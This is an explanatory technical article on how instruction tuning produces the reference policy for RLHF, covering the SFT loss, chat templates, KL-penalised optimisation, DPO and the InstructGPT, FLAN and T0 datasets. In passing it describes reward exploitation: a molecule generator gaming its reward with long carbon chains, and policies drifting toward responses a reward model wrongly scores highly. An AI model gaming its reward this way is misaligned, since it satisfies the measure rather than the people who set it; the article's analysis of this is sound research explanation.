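# Instruction tuning as the reference policy for RLHF: what the datasets contain and how the SFT model shapes later optimisation

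## From a pretrained model to a reference policy

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model on written requests paired with good responses. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given responses to given prompts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward learned from people's preferences, usually after instruction tuning. The reinforcement learning (RL) then starts from the SFT model. In RL, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, which for a language model means the probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the SFT model usually serves as the reference policy, and training penalises the model for moving away from it.

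Whether a better SFT model makes later training easier depends on what "better" means, and that depends on what the SFT model is for.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, which means trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Given a question, it therefore produces a likely continuation of a document containing that question. The continuation may be an answer or more questions, since questions often appear in lists, quizzes and exam papers. In an example from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

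*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows outputs from GPT-3, then OpenAI's main base model. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories. When asked what a list in some code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options but no answer. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, so it was unreliable more than incapable. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

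Base models differ in how often they answer a question rather than continue its text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 competition mathematics questions with no surrounding text, and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or continued it. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, but both it and the Llama model answered more often when the question was wrapped in a suitable template. The researchers hypothesise that Qwen's pretraining text already contained questions joined to answers, which would make these base models "SFT-like" before any fine-tuning. If so, an experiment that starts from Qwen2.5 to skip SFT still uses a model that has had some similar training.

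### The SFT loss, chat templates and masking

A language model writes a response one token at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the response and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$. The SFT loss on one example is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the response tokens:

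$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole response then has probability 0.36, and the loss is about 1.02. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the dataset.

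The SFT loss rewards only exact imitation. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) shows this by rewriting the SFT gradient as an RL gradient. The implied reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ when the model reproduces the demonstration (the example response) word for word, and zero for any other response, however good. SFT also trains the model to predict each token after a correct prefix that somebody else wrote. In use, the model has to continue its own text, mistakes included, so errors can compound (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026). RL instead trains the model on responses it has sampled itself.

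Before training, a chat template converts each example into a single string of tokens. The template gives every message a role and encloses it in special tokens that ordinary text does not contain. The three traditional roles are the system (standing instructions, such as a persona or today's date), the user and the assistant. When the model is in use, the string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes until it produces an end token. RL and preference training use the same format. The choice of template can greatly affect performance. Liu and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, and 0.0% when the question was placed in the template DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

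The model reads the prompt during training, but the training code computes the loss only on response tokens, a practice known as prompt masking. The usual reason, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the model should learn to write the assistant's response, not predict the user's question. In a conversation with several turns, developers can compute the loss on every assistant turn or only the last one. If they use only the last, they can still train on every reply by splitting a conversation of $N$ assistant turns into $N$ examples, each ending with a different reply.

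Masking is a convention, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes training on the instruction as well, leaving out only the template tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt tokens and response tokens separate weights, which the standard loss sets to 0 and 1. In a direct comparison on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 30,000 synthetic examples, *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports an average score of 38.7 with masking and 39.4 without. Leaving out English and French widened the gap, to 29.7 with masking and 31.8 without. This is one pair of runs in a low-resource setting, which is too little evidence to overturn the convention.

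### Four kinds of record

Instruction-tuning datasets mix several kinds of record, illustrated below with invented examples. Under standard masking with the loss on the final turn, only the right-hand column contributes to the loss.

| Kind of record | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn question and answer | "Why does bread go stale?" | "Mostly because the starch in it slowly recrystallises, which makes the crumb firm." |
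| Multi-turn dialogue | "Which river runs through Vienna?", then the earlier reply "The Danube.", then "Where does it end?" | "It flows into the Black Sea." |
| Task instruction with input | "List the dates in this text as YYYY-MM-DD, one per line, with no other words. Text: The lease began on 3 May 2019 and ended on 1 June 2021." | "2019-05-03" and, on the next line, "2021-06-01" |
| Chain-of-thought trace | "A train leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" | "95 minutes is 1 hour and 35 minutes. One hour after 14:40 is 15:40. Another 35 minutes makes 16:15. The train arrives at 16:15." |

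The tokens that count toward the loss determine what a model can learn from each record. Training on the bread record makes the model more likely to follow a question with an answer and to stop when the answer is complete. The river record also trains the model to use context, because "it" has no meaning without the first exchange. The lease record trains the model to separate an instruction from the material it applies to, and makes a friendly opening sentence less likely because the demonstration has none. Most of the tokens in the train record are intermediate steps, so most of the loss comes from them and the model learns to write such steps out. A real trace may be thousands of tokens long, and if the loss is a plain sum over tokens, one such trace can outweigh many short answers.

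These points are inferred from the form of the loss, not measured. One experiment suggests that pairing requests with responses matters less than it appears to. Instruction tuning, strictly defined, trains a model to estimate the probability of a response given an instruction. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that training on the responses alone also yields models that follow instructions, so much of the link between a request and its answer must already exist in the base model. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly says that its whole procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, using less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

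### The RLHF pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues set out the sequence that became the standard description of RLHF, and they used it to produce InstructGPT.

1. SFT. Contractors write demonstrations of good responses, and the developers fine-tune the base model on them.
2. Comparisons. The developers sample several responses to the same prompt, and contractors rank them. For InstructGPT a contractor saw between four and nine at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.
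3. Reward model. From these pairs the developers train a model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward.
4. RL. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the RL algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The reward model $r$ learns by minimising the following loss, averaged over pairs in which people preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$:

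$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, a person is equally likely to prefer either one, and if one response's reward is higher by 1, the chance that a person prefers it is about 73%. Only differences matter, so the absolute level of the reward is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

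In the last step, training maximises the reward minus a penalty, which is a coefficient β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers can also repeat the steps from the second onwards, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's responses.

Three algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the current policy and raises the probability of tokens that led to a higher reward than a second, learned model had predicted. It also limits how much each update can gain by changing a token's probability. This limit compares the policy with its own state just before the update, whereas the KL penalty compares it with the fixed reference, which may be thousands of updates old. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not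 use the second model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each by its distance from the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every response in the group earns the same reward, the prompt contributes nothing to learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model and samples no responses during training. It trains on preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of the reference policy.

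### Three jobs for the SFT model

In the standard pipeline the SFT model does three separate things.

RL training starts from the SFT model and can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. Liu and colleagues point out that if the starting policy never samples a response that reaches the correct answer, there is no reward signal and RL cannot improve the policy.

The SFT model serves as the reference policy in the KL penalty. The policy incurs little penalty for adopting a response to which the SFT model assigns high probability, and a large one for adopting a response to which it assigns very low probability. The penalty depends on $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, the SFT model's log-probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$, which SFT raises for each demonstration. The choice of demonstrations therefore still affects training after SFT has ended.

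The SFT model also generates many of the responses that people compare. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons came from supervised policies and some from policies already trained with PPO. The reward model therefore learned mainly from SFT-style text, and its scores are most trustworthy on text of that kind. This is the usual reason for anchoring the policy to the SFT model, since the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model is accurate.

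The model that starts the RL, the model the KL penalty is measured from, and the model that writes the compared responses don't have to be the same. DeepSeek started the RL for R1-Zero from a base model with no SFT. Ouyang and colleagues, trying to recover lost scores on public benchmarks, measured the KL penalty from GPT-3 instead of from the model that began the RL, and got similar results. The compared responses can come from any model, since the reward model's loss has no term for who wrote them. But if the comparisons come from one model and the KL penalty is measured from another, a policy that stays close to the second model may still produce responses on which the reward model is unreliable.

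The SFT model also needs different properties for each job. As a starting policy, it should sample at least some excellent responses. As an anchor, it should give reasonable probability to the responses that developers eventually want. As a source of comparisons, it should produce responses that differ in ways people can judge. A single benchmark score for the model doesn't directly measure any of these properties.

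### Human preferences and checkable answers

Much of the recent evidence on SFT and RL comes from a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, in *Course on RLHF and post-training*, describes it as the same RL loop with a verification function in place of the reward model. The function might compare a final answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem, or run a program against a set of tests.

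RLHF exists because responses to most requests can't be checked automatically. For example, no function can verify that a condolence letter is tactful. OpenAI said it used human preferences because the problems it wanted to solve were complex and subjective, and simple automatic metrics did not fully capture them.

Switching to RLVR removes one of the SFT model's roles, because RLVR needs no comparisons. It often removes a second role, as the reference for the KL penalty. According to the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL distance to a reference policy, but Lambert's course says that before tool use arrived, developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty. Liu and colleagues set its coefficient, β, to zero throughout. They explain that a rule-based checker does not become less accurate as the policy moves away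 from its starting point, and that dropping the penalty avoids holding a reference model in memory. A run without the penalty tests the SFT model only as a starting policy, not as an anchor.

The reward signal also differs. A checker typically rewards only correct answers, so an SFT model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts may give RL little to learn from. A reward model gives every response a graded score, including poor ones, so the policy can raise its score from almost any starting point, but it may do so by moving towards responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. An SFT model that helps in mathematics by making rare correct solutions more frequent may therefore do little for RLHF, where the harder problem is often keeping the policy among responses that the reward model can score accurately.

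## How the reference policy determines the result: the mathematics

For any reward and any β, exactly one policy gives the best balance of reward and KL penalty. It is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted by the reward. We can therefore calculate how much a better SFT model helps, at least for the best policy training could reach.

### The objective

For each prompt $x$, RL with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

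$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses the policy writes. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

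The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 1 nat, the policy gives its own responses about 2.7 times the probability that the reference gives them (as a geometric mean), and at 10 nats about 22,000 times.

The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters. A policy that drops responses holding half of the reference's probability and scales up the rest has a KL of only 0.69 nats, but the KL is infinite if the policy ever writes a response to which the reference gives zero probability. Sources name this direction inconsistently. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) calls it "reverse", while *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng,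 Viano and colleagues, 2026) calls the same formula "forward".

Training code usually estimates the penalty one token at a time. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the penalty for each token is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, and the reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the response. If the policy gives a token probability 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.3, the penalty is about 1.1β. The penalty is negative for a token that is less probable under the policy than under the reference, but the average penalty over the policy's responses can't fall below zero.

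### Deriving the best policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation for a policy that can take the form of any probability distribution. It starts by moving the KL term inside the average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can go inside the logarithm too:

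$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, but it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y')/\beta\big)$$

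Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

The effect of the reference is easiest to see by comparing two responses to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

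If $y_1$ and $y_2$ have equal rewards, their probability ratio at the optimum is the same as in the SFT model. Any tendency in length, tone or formatting that does not affect the reward therefore remains at the optimum. If the SFT model makes $y_1$ a thousand times less likely than $y_2$, the reward for $y_1$ must be 6.9β higher for the two to become equally likely.

If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = 0$, then $\pi^*(y \mid x) = 0$ for any finite reward. Language models rarely produce exact zeros, because softmax gives every token a positive probability. But the probability of a long response is the product of its token probabilities, so it can be extremely small. A response with probability $10^{-30}$ under the SFT model needs a reward about $69\beta$ higher to become more likely than one the SFT model writes nearly always.

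The reward and β affect the optimum only through their ratio. Doubling both leaves the optimum unchanged, so two papers' values of β aren't comparable unless their rewards are on the same scale. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt also changes nothing, because the constant cancels against $Z(x)$.

### The reference as a Bayesian prior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and renormalises to give a posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence, and the best policy as the posterior. Its appendix sets β to 1, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for any β.

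Korbak and colleagues use offensiveness as an example. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then $\exp(r)$ is that probability, and the optimum is the original model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. They also consider a strict rule against curse words, which gives likelihood 0 to any text with a curse word and 1 to every other text. The posterior then assigns zero probability to texts with curse words and keeps all other texts in their original proportions.

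On this reading, β controls how strong the evidence is. With a large β, two responses with different rewards have nearly the same likelihood, so the posterior stays close to the prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as producing only a modest update.

The Bayesian reading also explains why a prior of zero is permanent. Evidence can only redistribute belief among possibilities that the prior allows. If SFT has given a response a probability near zero, preference data in favour of it can only multiply that tiny probability.

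Korbak and colleagues mainly argue that, without the penalty, a policy that maximises reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and the best policy would show it even if exploration were faultless and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty makes variety part of the objective by preserving the variety of the reference policy.

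When β is small but positive, responses with equal reward keep their relative proportions from the reference policy. At β = 0, any split between them is equally good, so a policy that always repeats one correct proof scores as well as one that writes ten different ones. RLVR without a KL penalty has β = 0, so how much variety remains depends on the training process.

Korbak and colleagues say that their account gives little guidance on choosing β and doesn't yet explain why Bai and colleagues (2022) found that reward during RLHF rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The formula does give this relationship in a simple case. If the rewards of the reference's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the optimum gains $s^2/\beta$ in average reward at a KL of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain equals $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This is only suggestive, because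 it describes a series of optima at different values of β, not the path of one training run. But it does mean that the gain available for a given KL depends on how much the SFT model's responses differ in reward, so reweighting them achieves little if they are all about equally good.

### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty is older than RLHF for language models and comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note, kept a frozen copy as the prior, and trained another copy with RL. The reward came from hand-written rules of music theory, such as staying in key, rather than from human preferences.

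In the pretrained network's melodies, 63.3% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated passage. RL with the prior reduced this to almost zero, and listeners rated the new melodies as more pleasing. RL on the music rules alone produced notes that the original network gave an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for random choices among the 38 possible actions.

Even in this early work, the trained policy inherited some of the prior's tendencies. One of the three training methods multiplied the prior's probabilities directly into the policy, and its melodies still contained some runs of repeated notes, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to the pretrained network's strong bias towards repetition. In a second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, the model could exploit the reward by writing long chains of carbon atoms. Carbon was highly probable under the prior, so a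 KL penalty did little to discourage these chains, and the researchers had to add a separate penalty. A KL penalty discourages responses that are improbable under the reference policy, but some bad responses may be probable under it.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to training from human comparisons, following Jaques and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters in the version they used, against a reward model. To the reward they added the term

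$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\rho$ was the original language model. For the tasks of continuing a story in a given style, $\rho$ had already had supervised fine-tuning on books.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the KL penalty. It encourages varied output, it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and in the style tasks it was also part of the task definition. People judged only whether a continuation was happy or vividly descriptive, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference policy therefore supplied requirements that the human comparisons didn't cover. An SFT model does the same in RLHF when the demonstrations it was trained on contain good habits that raters aren't asked to judge.

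### How DPO follows from the same formula

Given a reward, the formula yields the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues obtained DPO by running it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward model's loss, which rests on a standard model of preferences called the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the difference between two rewards. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. This is what makes the method practical, because computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. What is left of each reward is β times a log-ratio of probabilities. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, the log-ratio is

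$$h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

and the DPO loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\beta h(y)$ in place of each reward. The rewards come from human preferences, as in RLHF, but the policy itself now represents them.

The loss still contains the reference policy. When training starts from the reference, both log-ratios are zero and the implied preference is 50% for every pair. If people prefer $y_w$ 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, training must multiply the odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$ by $\exp(1/\beta)$ to match that preference. This factor is about 7.4 at β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, their default.

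Fitting the preferences perfectly can still leave the model more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one. If the SFT model gives the rejected response ten times the probability of the preferred one, then at β = 0.5 the 7.4-fold correction still leaves the rejected response about 1.35 times as likely. The order reverses only if the reward difference is large enough relative to β.

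The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. The model may then move probability to responses outside the pair.

For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference whenever they have it, ideally the one that generated the compared responses. If it is unavailable, they first train a model on the preferred responses with supervised fine-tuning and use that instead.

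### A weak and a strong SFT model

Take a prompt with a checkable answer, where good answers earn a reward of 1 and bad answers earn 0. A weak SFT model gives good answers a total probability of 0.02, and a strong one gives them 0.30. Every good answer has the same reward, so the formula multiplies them all by the same factor, and their total probability $p$ becomes

$$p^* = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

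At β = 0.5, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 7.39. For the weak model, good answers have a weight of 0.02 × 7.39 = 0.148 and bad ones 0.98, so the optimised policy gives a good answer about 13% of the time. With the same reward and β, the strong model's weights are 0.30 × 7.39 = 2.217 and 0.70, so its optimised policy gives a good answer about 76% of the time.

The weak model can match the strong one only by moving much further from its reference. The smallest KL divergence that raises the probability of good answers from $p$ to $q$ is

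$$q \log \frac{q}{p} + (1 - q) \log \frac{1 - q}{1 - p}$$

To reach an average reward of 0.76, the weak model needs about 2.43 nats of KL divergence from its reference policy and the strong model about 0.45. At β = 0.5, the weak model's penalty would be 1.21, leaving it with a worse total than if it had never trained. The strong model's penalty would be 0.22.

The advantage depends on β, as the optimal probabilities of a good answer show:

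| β | Weak SFT model (0.02) | Strong SFT model (0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.9999 |

At β = 0.1 the two optima are practically the same. Low values are common. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 on one dataset and 0.03 on another, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's responses. At β = 0.1, one standard deviation of extra reward multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000, whether or not the reward is correct. That is enough to outweigh most differences between two reasonable SFT models.

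### pass@k, coverage and learning signal

The other advantage of the strong model comes from sampling. If each response has probability $p$ of being good, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent responses is good is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose RL samples eight responses, or rollouts, per prompt. The weak model produces at least one good answer about 15% of the time, and the strong model about 94% of the time. The weak model would need about 141 rollouts per prompt to match the strong model.

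Coverage is how readily a model produces good responses under repeated sampling, though theoretical work also uses the word for formal limits on how far a policy's probabilities can exceed the reference's. An average score can hide large differences in coverage. For example, two SFT models could both score 30% on a set of problems, with one solving each problem 30% of the time and the other always solving three problems in ten and never solving the rest. Their pass@8 scores would be 94% and 30%. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy would score 76% with the first model as the reference but still 30% with the second, because reweighting can't raise the probability of a good answer when it is already zero or one.

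In GRPO, the score of each response within its group, called its advantage, sets how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}$$

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every numerator zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. A KL penalty can still contribute a gradient, but it only pulls the policy back towards the reference.

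With one good answer in eight, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The good answer then has an advantage of about 2.6 and each bad answer about −0.4. A rare success therefore produces a strong update, but 85% of the weak model's groups contain no success.

A group of eight answers gives no reward signal if all are correct or all are wrong. An SFT model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all eight right about 66% of the time, so only about a third of its groups give any signal. Groups give a signal most often when the model succeeds about half the time. Improving the SFT model therefore gives more signal on hard problems and less on easy ones, so the RL prompts have to become harder as the model improves.

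The better optimum and the greater learning signal matter under different conditions. The better optimum depends on the KL penalty, so it matters most when β is large relative to the differences in reward, and plays no role in an RLVR run without a penalty. The greater learning signal doesn't depend on β. It matters most when the reward is all-or-nothing, because the graded scores of a learned reward model rarely tie.

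### The optimum and the trained policy

The formula gives the optimal policy but does not guarantee that training reaches it. It depends on the reward, β and the reference policy, but not on the starting policy. If two runs share these three terms but start from different models, they have the same optimum, and any lasting difference between their results arises because at least one run did not reach it.

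Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall using a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and a reward from a classifier of positive and negative reviews, which stood in for human judges. Because they knew the reward function, they could estimate the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference and weighting each by $\exp(r/\beta)$. After 2 million training continuations, the number in their main experiments, the policies were still significantly below the optimal reward for their KL divergence. More training largely closed the gap. Estimating the optimum at larger KL divergences would have taken too many samples, because the reference rarely produces the continuations that the optimal policy would write.

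They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For a fixed reward, the formula allows only one optimum at each β, so at least some of those runs probably hadn't reached it. To address this, they adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, such as 10 nats for the task of writing happy continuations.

Even with more training, a model may not reach the ideal distribution. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent it with any setting of its weights. The derivation also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that helps on one prompt can change the responses to another.

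Lowering β therefore only partly makes up for a weak SFT model. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the weak model gives a good answer more than 99% of the time, but at the start of training about 85% of the groups of eight answers sampled from the model contain no good answer.

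## InstructGPT: 13,000 demonstrations against a million public task examples

OpenAI had already used human preferences to train models for single tasks, such as summarising. With InstructGPT, the origin of the standard RLHF pipeline, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to almost anything a customer might ask. All the InstructGPT rewards come from a model of human preferences. They also compared training on their roughly 13,000 demonstrations with training on about a million examples built from public datasets, and the demonstrations gave better results.

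### The demonstrations

The SFT training set has 12,725 prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of them and customers wrote 1,430. About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations for all the prompts.

Contractors wrote most of the prompts because customers at first seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3. They invented some tasks freely and based others on the uses that people had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained a first model on this data and released it in early 2021. Customers then typed instructions into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, and these instructions became the customer prompts.

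The total of 12,725 overstates the number of separate tasks. For some prompts, a contractor wrote one instruction and several query-response pairs. The instruction might be to give the sentiment of a tweet, with tweets as the queries and "Positive" or "Negative" as the responses. The researchers made $K$ training examples from $K$ such pairs, each with one response as the target and the other $K-1$ pairs in the prompt. Five labelled tweets would therefore give five examples of one instruction. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many distinct instructions the dataset contains.

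These worked examples probably explain why the contractors' prompts are so long, with a median of 324 tokens against 67 for customers' prompts. The demonstrations are short, with a median of 18 tokens on contractors' prompts and 39 on customers'. A contractor asked to use "serendipity" in a sentence wrote one sentence of 14 words. A contractor asked for a shopping list from a recipe wrote nine ingredients separated by commas, the first one misspelled. The final InstructGPT model answered the serendipity prompt with 55 words, including an unrequested definition. This is only one sample, but it shows that the trained policy doesn't always stay as brief as the demonstrations.

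Most of the SFT prompts were also unlike the prompts later used to train the model with RL. All 31,144 RL training prompts came from customers, and their median length was 62 tokens, compared with 283 for the SFT prompts.

### What customers asked for

Contractors sorted customers' prompts into ten use cases. The examples below paraphrase ones that the researchers invented to resemble real requests.

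| Use case | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear who goes to the beach |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | List five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career |
| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Translate a sentence into Spanish |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | Summarise a text for a young schoolchild |
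| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is, from 1 to 10 |
| Other | 3.5% | Look up "cowboy" on Google |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of the story supplied |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the course titles in a table |

These shares describe the reward model's data, not the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues say the RL prompts had a similar mix, but they give no breakdown by use case for the SFT data. The SFT mix may well have been different, since contractors marked 27.4% of the SFT training prompts as "closed domain" (the answer should use only information in the prompt), compared with 19.4% of the reward-model prompts.

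### FLAN and T0

Two projects in 2021 had used a much cheaper source of instruction data, the public datasets that natural language processing (NLP) researchers had spent years building for tasks such as translation and sentiment classification. A template can turn each record in such a dataset into an instruction and a response.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, did this for 62 datasets and called the resulting model FLAN. They wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive.

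*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes T0, a similar project that collected templates from 36 contributors. One example is for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Each record contains a premise, a hypothesis and a numerical label. The input template is "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", and the output template turns the label into "yes", "maybe" or "no".

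Suppose a record has the premise "the shop closes at six every day" and the hypothesis "the shop is open at eight on Tuesday evening". The template turns these into a readable question, and the whole response is "no". A dataset with 100,000 such records yields 100,000 training examples without anyone writing a new response.

FLAN and T0 both did well on standard benchmarks. Wei and colleagues held out whole types of task from FLAN's training, then compared it with GPT-3 on those tasks, giving neither model worked examples in the prompt. With the best template for each dataset, FLAN scored higher on 20 of 25. Models trained on the same records without the instructions did substantially worse on unseen tasks. T0 had about a sixteenth as many parameters as GPT-3 and matched or beat it on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

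### The comparison

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) separately on FLAN's 1.2 million examples and on a random million of the 96 million in T0++, the broadest version of the T0 data. For each dataset, they chose the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the highest reward-model score. Both chosen checkpoints had trained on 896,000 examples. The FLAN model's score had levelled off after about 400,000, so longer training on the same data would probably not have helped.

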